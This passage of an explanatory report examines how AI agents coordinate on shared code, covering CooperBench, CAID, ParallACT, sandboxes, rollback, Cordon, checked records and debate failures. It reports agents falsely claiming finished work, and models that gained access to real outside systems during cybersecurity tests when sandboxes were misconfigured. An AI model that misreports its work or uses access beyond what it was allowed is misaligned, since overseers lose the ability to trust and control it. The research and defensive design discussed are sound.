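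A schema can also include what the developer knows about the answer. One of Nguyen and colleagues' tasks was to join the last letters of four names. Telling the decoder that the answer had exactly four letters helped more than enforcing the format alone, with gains of up to 17.4% on this task and a longer version of it. In the shop, an upper limit of 200 would rule out 500 and give 50 all the probability. But if the owner had asked for 250, the same limit would force the planner to write a smaller number, and nobody would see an error. A check after the message is written would at least have rejected 250 and drawn attention to the limit.

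Developers can avoid most of the loss of accuracy that a format causes by letting the model reason first and format its answer afterwards. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Turning on the model's built-in reasoning improved 43 and worsened 11. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that takes less computation. The model writes freely until it produces a particular token, and only then does the constraint apply. This added fewer than 15 tokens in the paper's later experiments.

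Putting a "reason" field inside the JSON is less dependable than letting the model reason freely and then producing the JSON in a second call. In Nguyen and colleagues' letter task, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% with the field, with large swings between prompt wordings, and 91.6% with the second call. Qwen3-8B, however, did better with the field. The order of the fields also matters, because a model can't use reasoning it hasn't written yet. Claude writes required fields before optional ones, so an optional reasoning field comes after a required answer. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal. It recommends leaving the reasoning to the model's separate thinking stage and asking only for a short explanation in the message.

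## Whether separate workspaces help agents work together

When each agent works in its own container or worktree, it can see the other's code only after a merge, and until then it has to rely on messages. Two experiments from 2026 isolated coding agents in this way. In CooperBench, a pair of isolated agents did much worse than a single agent, while CAID found that a team of isolated agents did better than a single agent. These results are compatible because the experiments differed in almost everything except the isolation.

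### Two features in two containers

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two features to add to the same code. The features are small, with an average of 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote joint solutions to confirm that both could coexist. They also chose features that overlap, and in 77.3% of the tasks their own separate solutions conflict when merged.

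Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works in its own container. The agents can send each other free-text messages at any time, and the harness puts each message into the recipient's next prompt. When both agents finish, software merges their changes. If the ordinary merge doesn't produce working code, the software tries keeping both agents' lines, and then tries a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

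A single GPT-5 agent building both features succeeded on 315 tasks (48%), while a pair of GPT-5 agents succeeded on 183 (28%). With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a single agent succeeded on 307 (47%) and a pair on 168 (26%). Khatua and colleagues summarise these results by saying that pairs succeed about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent.

Neither the difficulty of the code nor the need to split the work seems to explain the drop. In the October 2026 conference version of their paper, Khatua and colleagues report that the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone. Pairs of human developers solved nine tasks out of ten under the same constraints.

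On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Each added agent is another part that can fail, but independent failures would have lowered success only to about 47% with four agents. These tasks were also much easier than average, since pairs normally succeeded about a quarter of the time.

Letting agents message each other did not produce a statistically significant gain in final success for any of the five models. Some models used as much as 20% of their steps to communicate, and for most models this significantly reduced merge conflicts. With only git's ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. But once the software had also tried its other ways of merging, the success rate was 27.9% in both cases. Apparently, the agents were working to prevent conflicts that the merging software could have resolved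 anyway.

Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in the first turn had merge conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. This is only a correlation, and an agent may find it easier to plan early when the work is easy to divide. But the pattern held in seven of the eight groups when the researchers sorted tasks by difficulty, which makes that explanation less likely.

### Agreeing where to edit and agreeing what to build

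Khatua and colleagues explain the weak effect of messages by distinguishing two kinds of agreement. *Spatial coordination* means agreeing on who edits which lines, and *semantic coordination* means agreeing on what the code should do. Git reports a *merge conflict* when two sets of changes affect the same part of a file. Spatial coordination is enough to avoid these conflicts, but it doesn't prevent incompatible changes that merge cleanly, like those of the two shop coders.

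The main example comes from Jinja, a tool for generating web pages from templates. Jinja's `groupby` filter can, for instance, group a list of users by city. One agent had to add a `case_sensitive` option, which controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group. It had to be off by default to match Jinja's existing filter for sorting. The other agent had to add a `reverse` option, which puts the groups in descending order. Both options belong in the same function signature (the line that lists a function's parameters), so the agents had to coordinate.

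The two agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words. They agreed that the shared code was in lines 1161–1230 and worked out who would insert what. To avoid a merge conflict, the agent working on `reverse` put both options in its own copy. It then reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default, which was wrong. Its partner had the right value but didn't notice the mistake, and the task failed. A message containing only `case_sensitive: bool = False` could have prevented this.

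A typed message would probably have helped here. If the harness had required both agents to submit the final signature with a field for each default value, a program could have compared the two and reported the mismatch. It couldn't have determined which agent was right, but the agents would have had to discuss it. This check works only when the disagreement is visible in the signature. In the shop example, switching order totals from euros to cents changes what a number means without changing its name or type, so both coders could submit identical signatures and still break free shipping.

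A clean merge can also lose work. In another task, the agents agreed that an image-loading function should first correct a photo's orientation and then crop it. Both said they expected no conflicts, and git found none. But the merged function had no code to correct the orientation, so the test failed.

### Promises a partner can't check

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause:

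| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent explains where it will insert some code, and its partner carries on as if that code won't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promises to add a check at lines 100–104 and reports that it has done so, but the merged code lacks the check |
| Communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

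These shares amount to 21, 16 and 13 runs, so the causes could easily rank differently in another sample. The shares also depend on the researchers' judgement about what each agent believed.

Isolation makes broken commitments particularly hard to catch. If two agents share a folder, one can open a file to check whether the other did what it promised. In CooperBench, an agent could rely only on what its partner told it. In one run, an agent announced that it had added two parameters to a function, with a tick beside the claim, but the merged code contained only one of them. This is a false completion, like the shop coder's `"tests_passed": true`, and sending it as a typed message wouldn't have made it easier to check.

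Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may add to the problem by teaching models to distrust claims they can't verify, though they didn't test this. Such distrust is sensible with an unknown user but unhelpful with a partner whose work is hidden. They propose giving the partner something to check, such as the exact signature of a new function or a test of the combined code. Myers, in *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, also mentions screen sharing between agents.

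Agents in separate worktrees can still read each other's work once it has been committed (saved to the shared history), but access to a partner's code has its own risks. In May, CooperBench (2026) reran its benchmark tasks with GPT-5.5 and let the paired agents exchange code through git. In 32% of pairs, both agents submitted identical changes. Each had pulled in the other's work, and they had settled on a solution to one feature and lost the other.

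A more promising approach is to back each commitment with a test. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked one after another, each in its own container. The first agent built its feature and wrote a small program to check that it worked. The next agent started with a copy of that code and had to keep the check passing while adding its own feature. On 14 pairs of heavily overlapping features, this raised successes from five to eight. In all three extra successes, the later agent had previously broken the earlier agent's feature.

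On each of two other sets of tasks, however, agents had one fewer success with the checks than without. Each task was run only once, so all these differences could be due to chance. The checks also helped much less when agents worked at the same time. Those agents succeeded on three of the 14 overlapping pairs with checks and two without.

### A manager and a worktree for each agent

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, built a team around the tools that human programmers use to share code. Their system, CAID, has one manager agent and several engineer agents. It works as follows:

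1. The manager reads the project and builds a *dependency graph*, which records which pieces of work rely on which others. A piece is ready to assign only when everything it relies on has been finished and merged.
2. The manager groups closely related files together and sends each engineer an assignment in JSON. The assignment names a file and the functions to write, and includes instructions in prose.
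3. Each engineer works in its own worktree. It runs the relevant tests and has to fix any failures before it commits its work.
4. The manager merges the work into the main copy. If there is a merge conflict, the engineer whose work caused it fetches the latest main copy, resolves the conflict and submits the work again.
5. The manager updates the graph and gives the engineer another task, which starts from the latest merged code.

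Geng and Neubig tested CAID on two benchmarks. In Commit0-Lite, agents fill in the missing code of 16 Python libraries, and the score is the share of tests that pass. In PaperBench, agents write code to reproduce 20 research papers, and a judge model grades the result. CAID used four engineers for the libraries and two for the papers.

| Model | Commit0-Lite, one agent → CAID | PaperBench, one agent → CAID |
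|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 → 59.1 | 57.2 → 63.3 |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 → 57.0 | 10.5 → 36.1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 42.9 → 46.5 | 38.0 → 45.4 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 25.6 points on PaperBench and 14.7 on Commit0, both from MiniMax 2.5, which gained the most of the three models. Working alone, MiniMax 2.5 scored zero on 13 of the 20 papers, so much of its improvement came from earning some credit on papers where it had earned none. The other two models gained between 3.6 and 7.4 points, and GLM 4.7's gain on Commit0-Lite wasn't statistically significant. Even with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the single agent did better than CAID on seven of the 20 papers.

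CAID also used more computation than a single agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it cost about twice as much on PaperBench and more than four times as much on Commit0-Lite, and it took longer on both. When Geng and Neubig doubled the single agent's step limit from 100 to 200, its scores barely improved and sometimes fell. So extra computation probably doesn't explain all of CAID's gain, although CAID averaged 313 steps on Commit0-Lite, well above the doubled limit.

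To test the value of isolation directly, Geng and Neubig had a team share one workspace. The manager still divided up the work and told the engineers to stay out of each other's files. The scores match those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiment:

| Arrangement | Commit0-Lite | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.1 | 57.2 |
| Team in a shared workspace | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| Team with one worktree per engineer | 59.1 | 63.3 |

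On PaperBench, the team did slightly worse than one agent when its agents shared a workspace and clearly better when they had separate worktrees. Geng and Neubig's explanation is that the Commit0 libraries already have a file structure, so instructions alone can keep the engineers' work separate fairly well, while a research paper has none and the manager has to invent one.

This is the most direct evidence that separate workspaces help agents work together, but it isn't very strong. The significance tests compare CAID with a single agent, not with the shared workspace. Results also varied a lot between runs. Two CAID runs on the minitorch library passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests. A change of that size in one library moves the Commit0-Lite average by 1.6 points, so the three-point steps in that column could be noise. The 7.8-point difference on PaperBench is more convincing.

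### What still went wrong under a manager

The difference between the two minitorch runs came mostly from the manager's choices. In the better run, it assigned an engineer to `autodiff.py`, a file that much of the library depends on. In the worse run, it assigned several engineers to other files and none to that one, and the team passed only half as many tests as a single agent, which passed 17.4%. Worktrees couldn't help because the engineers were working on the wrong files, not interfering with each other.

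Adding engineer agents didn't reliably help. On Commit0-Lite, scores rose when the team grew from two engineers to four but fell when it grew to eight. On the simpy library, four engineers worked on separate files and passed 92.1% of the tests. With eight, the manager assigned different functions in the same file to several engineers, and the pass rate fell to 44.3%.

A few lines of code could have prevented that overlap. Every assignment has a field for the file, so the code could reject an assignment if another engineer is already working on the same file. CAID's prompt for library tasks instead allowed the manager to split a large file by function. The omission of `autodiff.py` is harder to catch. A program could list the unassigned files, but someone would still have to decide which were urgent.

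Geng and Neubig also tried having the manager review every engineer's code before merging it. On eight libraries, this raised the pass rate from 55.1% to 60.2% but increased the running time by about 64%.

### Why the results differ

CooperBench compared two isolated agents with one agent. Its poor results show that isolation and a message channel aren't enough for agents to work together well. They aren't evidence against isolation, because CooperBench didn't include a pair in a shared workspace. CAID had several advantages besides isolation.

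The most obvious difference is that CAID's tasks overlapped less. CooperBench uses features chosen because they affect the same code, while CAID's manager tried to keep related code with one engineer. A manager can't always do this. In the *CooperAgents* experiments, a planning agent tried to divide heavily overlapping features into independent parts, and 12 of the 14 merges had conflicts. According to CooperBench, this happened because nobody knows exactly which lines a change will affect until an agent has written it.

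The scoring also favours CAID. A CooperBench pair with one wrong default value fails the whole task, whereas a CAID team with one wrong function loses only the tests that depend on it. CAID's tasks were also bigger. One agent can easily hold two 50-line features in its context, but an entire library may not fit, so a team can help more.

CAID's manager knows the whole job, while each CooperBench agent knows only half. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, provide the best evidence that this matters. Their benchmark, ParallACT, gives two agents separate requests for the same code and tries many ways of organising the work. In *contradictory* tasks, the obvious solutions to the two requests need incompatible edits, though a joint solution exists. In *complementary* tasks, the two pieces of code have to connect,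 for example because one calls a function in the other. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on the following shares of 85 tasks:

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent that delegates both requests to others | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
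| Two agents in parallel, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents in parallel, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% |

In both of the last two rows, the agents are isolated but can message each other. Showing each agent its partner's request and telling them to solve both problems together raised success on contradictory tasks from 20% to 56%. Agents that knew both requests usually agreed on who would own the disputed code, and merge conflicts fell from 67% of runs to 18%. Some of the gain came from the 15% of conversations in which one agent did everything and the other withdrew.

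A manager that knows the whole job may therefore help mainly by sharing that knowledge. This isn't always possible. Mediratta and colleagues are interested in large projects where many developers each give their own agent a request and nobody collects all the requests in one place.

CAID also tests work before merging it, but testing each agent's part separately doesn't seem to be enough. When Mediratta and colleagues gave parallel agents the actual tests for their own requests, success on contradictory tasks reached only 38%, compared with 98% for a single agent with all the tests. In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks across the parallel arrangements, each agent's code passed its own tests but no way of merging the two passed all the tests. Almost all of these failures involved a merge conflict. In 53% of the failures on complementary tasks, the code merged cleanly but the two halves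 had mismatched names, function signatures or data formats.

CAID's tests are probably more useful because they can reveal a mismatch while someone can still fix it. Its engineers start new tasks from code that already includes their colleagues' finished work, whereas in CooperBench the merge came after both agents had stopped. The ParallACT results support this explanation, since having the agents work in turn raised success on contradictory tasks from 16% to 54% at almost the same cost. However, working in turn loses the speed of parallel work, and it doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep its partner's work. Agents overwrote their partner's work in 30% of handoffs when they could see the history of earlier edits, compared with 15% when they saw only the current files. They often seemed to mistake their partner's edits for failed attempts at their own task.

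Better message delivery would probably have helped the ParallACT agents a little. They had to check for messages themselves, and about a third of the messages went unread. Only 21–23% were read before the recipient made its first edit. CooperBench's harness delivered messages automatically, but the messages didn't make the agents succeed more often.

Neither CooperBench nor CAID shows whether JSON messages help. CooperBench's agents wrote only free text. CAID's manager always wrote its assignments in JSON, and Geng and Neubig didn't test the same team with prose assignments. They argue that structured communication avoids misalignment between agents, but their results can't separate its effect from those of the manager, the graph and the tests. The JSON also leaves the hardest part, the explanation of what the code should do, in a plain text field.

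### Newer models

In the GPT-5.5 rerun, pairs that could exchange code through git succeeded on 51% of tasks, and a single agent succeeded on 56%. This five-point gap is much smaller than GPT-5's 20-point gap. The change of model may explain much of the difference, but the rerun also gave the pairs git access and used different agent software.

CooperBench also tested a team with a lead and a member, which succeeded on 61% of tasks. The two agents shared a task list and a file for notes, and the lead combined both features into one working copy. Conflicts were even more common than in ordinary pairs, but the lead resolved most of them. In a smaller test on about 50 tasks, success fell from 62% to 33% without the shared notes and to 42% without the task list. Removing a formal coordination protocol, under which the lead reminded the member to mark items as done, raised success to 70% in the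 smaller test but made almost no difference on the full benchmark (62% without it and 61% with it). Shared records seem to have mattered much more than rules about reporting progress.

In 87% of the team's failures, no tests ran because the combined code didn't apply or couldn't load. A harness could detect this by trying to load the code before accepting it, without knowing anything about the features. Flaws in the benchmark may have caused some of these failures. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the 652 pairs as broken. If those pairs are broken, success rates on the full benchmark are too low for both single agents and teams.

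Du and colleagues also compared a single agent with pairs of agents running the same model on 47 tasks, each involving two features. The single agent succeeded on 26 tasks and did better than an ordinary pair. A pair using their system, Relic, succeeded on 28, only two more than the single agent.

In Relic, agents that keep running into the same problem can propose a rule, such as requiring a review and up-to-date test results before anyone merges a change to a shared interface. Once the team adopts a rule, the harness enforces it on later work. Du and colleagues tested the effect of enforcement by giving rules from earlier projects to new agents on a new project. The agents' code behaved correctly in 25.4% of cases without the rules, 34.6% when they could only read the rules, and 41.2% when the harness also enforced them.

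## What sandboxes, rollback and checked records guarantee

Even when Relic's harness enforced the team's rules, the agents' code behaved correctly less than half the time. Developers who expect mistakes this often can use sandboxes and rollback to limit the damage from each one. They can also keep a checked record, a log to which software adds an action only after checking it against the facts. This can stop other agents from building on a false claim.

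### What a sandbox limits

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly strict sandbox. Each command can read the system files it needs but can write only to a temporary copy of the working directory. The sandbox blocks network access by default. If a tool needs the network, its traffic goes through a proxy, a program that forwards requests only to approved hosts. A proxy can also add a password to outgoing requests, so the agent can use a service without holding the password.

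For the shop's coder, such limits would work roughly like this:

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still go wrong inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Changing anything outside the coder's copy of the code | Writing the wrong threshold in `shipping.py` |
| Processes | Stopping the live shop's server or using up the machine's memory | Testing with the wrong settings |
| Network | Contacting any host except the one that supplies software packages | Installing the wrong version of a package |
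| Credentials | Changing live orders, because the coder has only the test database's password | Deleting test data that another agent needs |

Every mistake in the last column is an action the coder has permission to take.

Zhou and colleagues add that isolation makes failures reproducible, which helps engineers diagnose them. An engineer can start a second run with the same files and software, but the model may still behave differently. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *ACRFence* that rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's output even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Repeating a run exactly would also require recording the model's replies and playing them back.

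Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* that worktrees separate code but not running programs. Agents in different worktrees still share network ports, databases and outside services unless the developer separates those too.

Suppose both of the shop's coders test against the same database. If one coder's test empties the orders table while the other's is counting orders, the second test fails, and the agent that ran it may try to fix code that was already correct. Or suppose both coders use port 8000 for a test server. The second server can't start because the port is taken, so the second coder's tests may reach the first coder's server and pass without running the new code.

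Díaz and colleagues suggest giving each worktree its own settings file, scratch database and range of ports. Containers usually keep ports separate, but they don't isolate a database that more than one of them connects to.

### Snapshot, act, check, then commit or restore

Rollback borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes either all take effect or all disappear. Boyang Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, applies it to single commands. (This is not the Yan who co-founded Cognition.) The procedure is as follows:

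1. The harness sorts the command into one of three classes. It runs read-only commands immediately and refuses destructive ones, such as formatting a disk. Everything else, such as installing a package, counts as uncertain.
2. Before an uncertain command, the harness takes a snapshot by copying the working directory.
3. It runs the command.
4. It checks the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. Zero normally means success.
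5. If the code is zero, the harness commits the changes by keeping them and deleting the snapshot. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent that the command failed.

Rolling back when a command returns a non-zero exit code works well for an installation that breaks halfway and would otherwise leave damaged packages. But the exit code shows only whether the command ran successfully. A command that mistakenly replaces 50 with 500 in `shipping.py` returns zero, so the harness keeps the wrong number. The check can also be too strict, because test programs usually return a non-zero code when a test fails, and a rollback could then delete the report explaining the failure. Running the project's tests before committing would be a better check.

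Boyang Yan's prototype handled all 80 test commands as intended. It ran 20 read-only commands, blocked 20 destructive ones, restored the files after 20 failures and kept 20 valid changes. The destructive commands were all on the prototype's own blocklist, so the test doesn't show whether it would stop dangerous commands missing from the list. The model had only about 26 million parameters, and the project directory was 250 MB.

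The paper reports a 14.5% slowdown, but its measurements don't support that figure. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of about 39%. Copying the directory took most of the extra time.

Rollback doesn't always restore files completely. Chen and colleagues compared rollback methods in 15 trials of scripted failures. With git's ordinary restore and reset commands, the task couldn't resume in any trial. A median of 73 differences from the original state remained, partly because git doesn't restore files it isn't tracking. Adding git's clean-up command allowed the task to resume in 12 trials, but failed where the agent had changed a file's permissions. Cordon, their own system, passed all 15.

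According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a complete rollback also removes or marks the abandoned steps in the agent's history and undoes any uncommitted writes to its long-term memory. Suppose the harness restores the shop's code but not the coder's history. The history still shows that the coder added the free-shipping rule, so the rollback may cause a false completion, in which the coder reports the task as finished even though the rule is no longer in the code.

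Even a perfect restore often wouldn't be enough for an agent to complete its task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, a few of them from the Berkeley dataset. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the original error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A single Claude instance labelled each run, so these numbers are approximate.

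Rollback is also hard to time because the original error typically came 18% of the way through a run, and most of the run passed before it had a visible effect. Restoring a snapshot taken just before the visible failure would also restore the error, while restoring one from before the error would discard most of the work. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state.

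Rollback is also uncommon in research systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### Why an email is different from a file

If the coder writes the wrong threshold in a file and the harness restores the file before anyone uses it, the mistake has no further effect. But if another agent has emailed the shop's customers to say that orders over 5 euros ship free, restoring that agent's container doesn't remove the email from their inboxes. It may also delete the agent's record of having sent the email, so that the agent sends it again.

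The usual remedy is a *compensating action*, a new action meant to offset the old one. In Boyang Yan's example, an agent starts a cloud server and then fails a later check. The harness would have to send the cloud provider a request to shut the server down. The shop could send a correction, but some customers may already have ordered.

Zheng and colleagues show how restoring an agent can repeat an action. In their example, an agent transfers $500 and then crashes. The transfer request carries a reference number, which banks use to recognise duplicates. The framework restores the agent to a point before the transfer, and the agent tries again. It writes a new request with a new reference number, so the bank pays another $500. An ordinary program would resend the original request, which the bank would reject as a duplicate.

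In a test with Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank, all ten restored runs repeated an action that had already gone through, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The researchers also collected reports of repeated tool calls and similar problems from 12 agent frameworks. Users of one framework, CrewAI, reported that it had re-sent emails. These reports show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but not how often.

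A harness could probably prevent the second payment by generating the reference number itself and keeping it outside the snapshot. Zheng and colleagues propose a more general remedy, which they had not yet built. It would log every irreversible action and, after a restore, have a model compare new requests with the log.

### Holding back effects until commit

Cordon avoids having to undo messages by delaying them. It treats a whole task as one transaction, with three phases:

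1. *Prepare.* Cordon applies the agent's file changes to a separate copy and puts outgoing messages in a queue. The agent can see its own changes, but nothing has reached the real files or the outside world.
2. *Validate.* Cordon checks the changes and messages together. It checks whether the agent had the necessary permissions and which earlier results each message drew on.
3. *Commit or abort.* If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the messages. If not, it discards both.

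Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent investigating an outage. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the team. Each step is reasonable on its own. Cordon has recorded that the message came from a summary of a file containing a secret, so it can stop the message before anyone receives it.

The test of Cordon used 45 workflows, each leading to a harmful action such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent carried out the action in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences prevented 14, detected another 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit. It made little difference to success rates on samples from two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, which went from 87.5% to 90.0% on one and stayed at 100% on the other.

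Chen and colleagues wrote the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon was built to catch, and they also built their own versions of the competing defences. The experiment is good evidence that checking a whole task can reveal harm that step-by-step checks miss, but much weaker evidence of how often Cordon would prevent harm in practice.

Cordon also doesn't check whether a message is true. The email about orders over 5 euros contains no secret, and the agent has permission to write to customers, so Cordon would probably release it, but the delay gives a person time to read it first.

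Some actions can't wait until the end of the task. For example, an agent that needs a booking number for its next step has to make the booking first. Cordon's guarantees cover only operations that pass through it and whose effects it can observe, so they may not cover an unsupported plugin. Cordon can't take back a message once it has released it. If it crashes while sending one, it resends the message only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed.

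### A settlement that checks every act

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested how much a checked record can guarantee when the agents using it go wrong. They built a simulated mining settlement in which five agents draw water, dig ore, haul it and deliver it. The agents can change the settlement only by submitting acts to a program, which checks each act against the settlement's actual state. If the act is possible, the program accepts it and adds it to a permanent log. Otherwise, it refuses the act and gives a specific reason, such as that a load of ore is already at its destination.

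Marsden and colleagues chose five properties in advance. The settlement should have a single accepted history. The checking program should refuse every invalid act with a reason, never accept the same work twice, and never accept a false claim that a duty is complete. Agents should also be able to recover their duties from the log alone. They then kept the checking program fixed and interfered with the agents, which were originally rule-based programs, not language models.

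| Change to the agents | What happened to them | What happened at the check |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the filter on what they remember | Accepted acts fell from 16.7 to 5.7 per week | It received no invalid acts |
| Stopping them mid-task and starting fresh sessions | They resumed their duties using the log | It accepted no work twice |
| Replacing them with a language model | They performed many more acts | It received 2,581 completion claims, all true |
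| Giving them false information | Those that believed it wasted about 900 acts per run | It refused all 5,455 resulting attempts |

No false completions occurred, but all 2,581 claims were true, so the program never had to reject one. Marsden and colleagues acknowledge that the property held without being tested under load. The result shows that DeepSeek V4 Flash reported its work accurately in this setting, but not that the check would catch a false claim such as the shop coder's `"tests_passed": true`.

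In a much harder test, the researchers told every agent about a load of ore that didn't exist. The agents trusted the source in three runs, and the message bypassed the trust check in three others. In all six runs, agents kept trying to act on the false information. The program refused every attempt, which kept the falsehood out of the log, but the agents still wasted between 837 and 961 acts in each run where they trusted the source. In three further runs, the agents distrusted the source and wasted none.

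The number of wasted acts depends partly on the rule-based agents' decision rules, which ignored refusals, so the agents kept trying. In a different test, where another agent had reserved something they needed, they retried about 41 times per run, while the language-model agents tried between one and three times. Language-model agents might also have wasted far fewer acts if given the false information, but Marsden and colleagues didn't give it to them.

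The restart results contrast with those from Zheng and colleagues' bank. Language-model agents restarted with only the log as memory, and the settlement still accepted no work twice. It could recognise repeated work because each load of ore has its own identity and can be delivered only once, whereas two transfers of $500 can both be legitimate. A developer can get some of the same protection by giving each job an identifier, like the shop's `ship-12`, and accepting its completion only once.

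One objection is that the program refused invalid acts because it was designed to. Marsden and colleagues reply that databases are also designed to stay consistent, yet testing whether they do so under load is still worthwhile. That is a fair reply for the refusals and restarts, where the agents did put the program under pressure, but the evidence is narrow. The company that built the settlement also ran the tests, which covered one simulated world and one language model, with three runs per condition. No agent had an incentive to look for a way around the check.

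A bigger obstacle to applying the result elsewhere is that the program could look up the truth. In other experiments, it had to infer something from evidence, and it made many mistakes. In one, saboteurs cut the supports in a mine at night, and the program later applied fixed rules to decide who was to blame for the collapse. It blamed an innocent party in 44 of 107 cases. With the same agents, this fell to 4 once the settlement also recorded how suddenly each warning sign had appeared.

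The settlement records whether a load of ore exists. Similarly, the shop's harness can look up whether `test_shipping.py` passed, but it has no record that shows whether the code does what the owner meant.

### Boundaries that aren't where the developer thinks

A sandbox's guarantees hold only if it is configured correctly. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environments connected. Anthropic also criticised the models' behaviour, but believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

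According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. It now wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to run monitoring that can stop a test in progress. Verifying the configuration also makes sense for ordinary agents. Before each job, the harness can try a connection that the sandbox should block, and cancel the job if the connection succeeds.

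The harness can also corrupt the record it is supposed to protect. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents led by an orchestrator. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The harness could have reported the crash as a failed run just as easily, and that would have been more accurate.

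## Failures that occur when every message is well formed

The mining settlement's program could reject a false claim because it could look up whether a load of ore existed. Agents also have to settle questions that can't be looked up, such as which explanation fits the evidence or whether a program is safe to release. They do this by exchanging messages, and the exchange can go wrong even if every message fits the schema.

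### Debates that settle on a wrong answer

In a *debate*, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Developers hope that one agent will catch another's mistake. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran debates on 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other subjects. In a typical debate, each agent first gave an answer and a confidence score independently. In later rounds, it saw the other agents' answers, scores and explanations before answering again. The debate stopped when the agents agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator picked an answer.

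The final answer was wrong in 3,543 debates, 3,211 of which had lasted more than one round. Language models sorted the errors in these longer debates into categories, and a debate could fall into more than one. Failures to recover from an error, such as ignoring a correction, appeared in 94.9% of them. Faulty consensus, such as agreeing before anyone had checked the evidence, appeared in 83.4%.

The 94.9% is less informative than it looks. A debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct something, so a model that knows the debate failed will nearly always find a failure to recover. The researchers therefore also took 500 debates that had ended correctly and had a model list the errors without seeing the outcome. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them. The comparison below leaves out the coding tasks:

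| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Consensus, of any kind | 51% | 93% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Recovery, of any kind | 37% | 94% |
| Keeping a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, so the outcome seems to have depended less on whether agents made mistakes than on whether they corrected them. The prompt for labelling failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong, which probably widened some of the gaps between the groups. But it should also have made reasoning errors look more common in failed debates, and they didn't.

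The agents' answers support the same conclusion without relying on anyone's labels. Groups ended with the right answer about 91% of the time when most agents started with it, but only about a third of the time when most started with a wrong one. Correct minorities had little influence. They changed the result in 5.8% of all debates and failed to change it in 13.5%. On ethics questions, the figures were 1.9% and 28.8%.

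Pitre and colleagues then compared debates on the same questions, changing one design choice at a time. Letting agents retrieve evidence made by far the largest difference, and it cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require linking several facts. Much of what looks like poor discussion may therefore result from agents lacking the facts they need.

Changing the team had much less effect. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven reduced reasoning errors but led groups to override correct minorities more often, and the failure rate didn't change significantly. Explicit roles such as "skeptic" and "verifier" had no detectable effect. Adding a supervisor reduced oscillation (switching back and forth between answers) but didn't reduce failures.

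These were mostly question-answering debates, so they provide little evidence about agents that share files or work on a project for hours. The agents ran on open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, all far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, did most of the labelling. Its labels matched human annotators' labels fairly well on a sample of 200 debates, scoring 0.84 out of 1 for the detailed categories.

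### The question that neither agent asks

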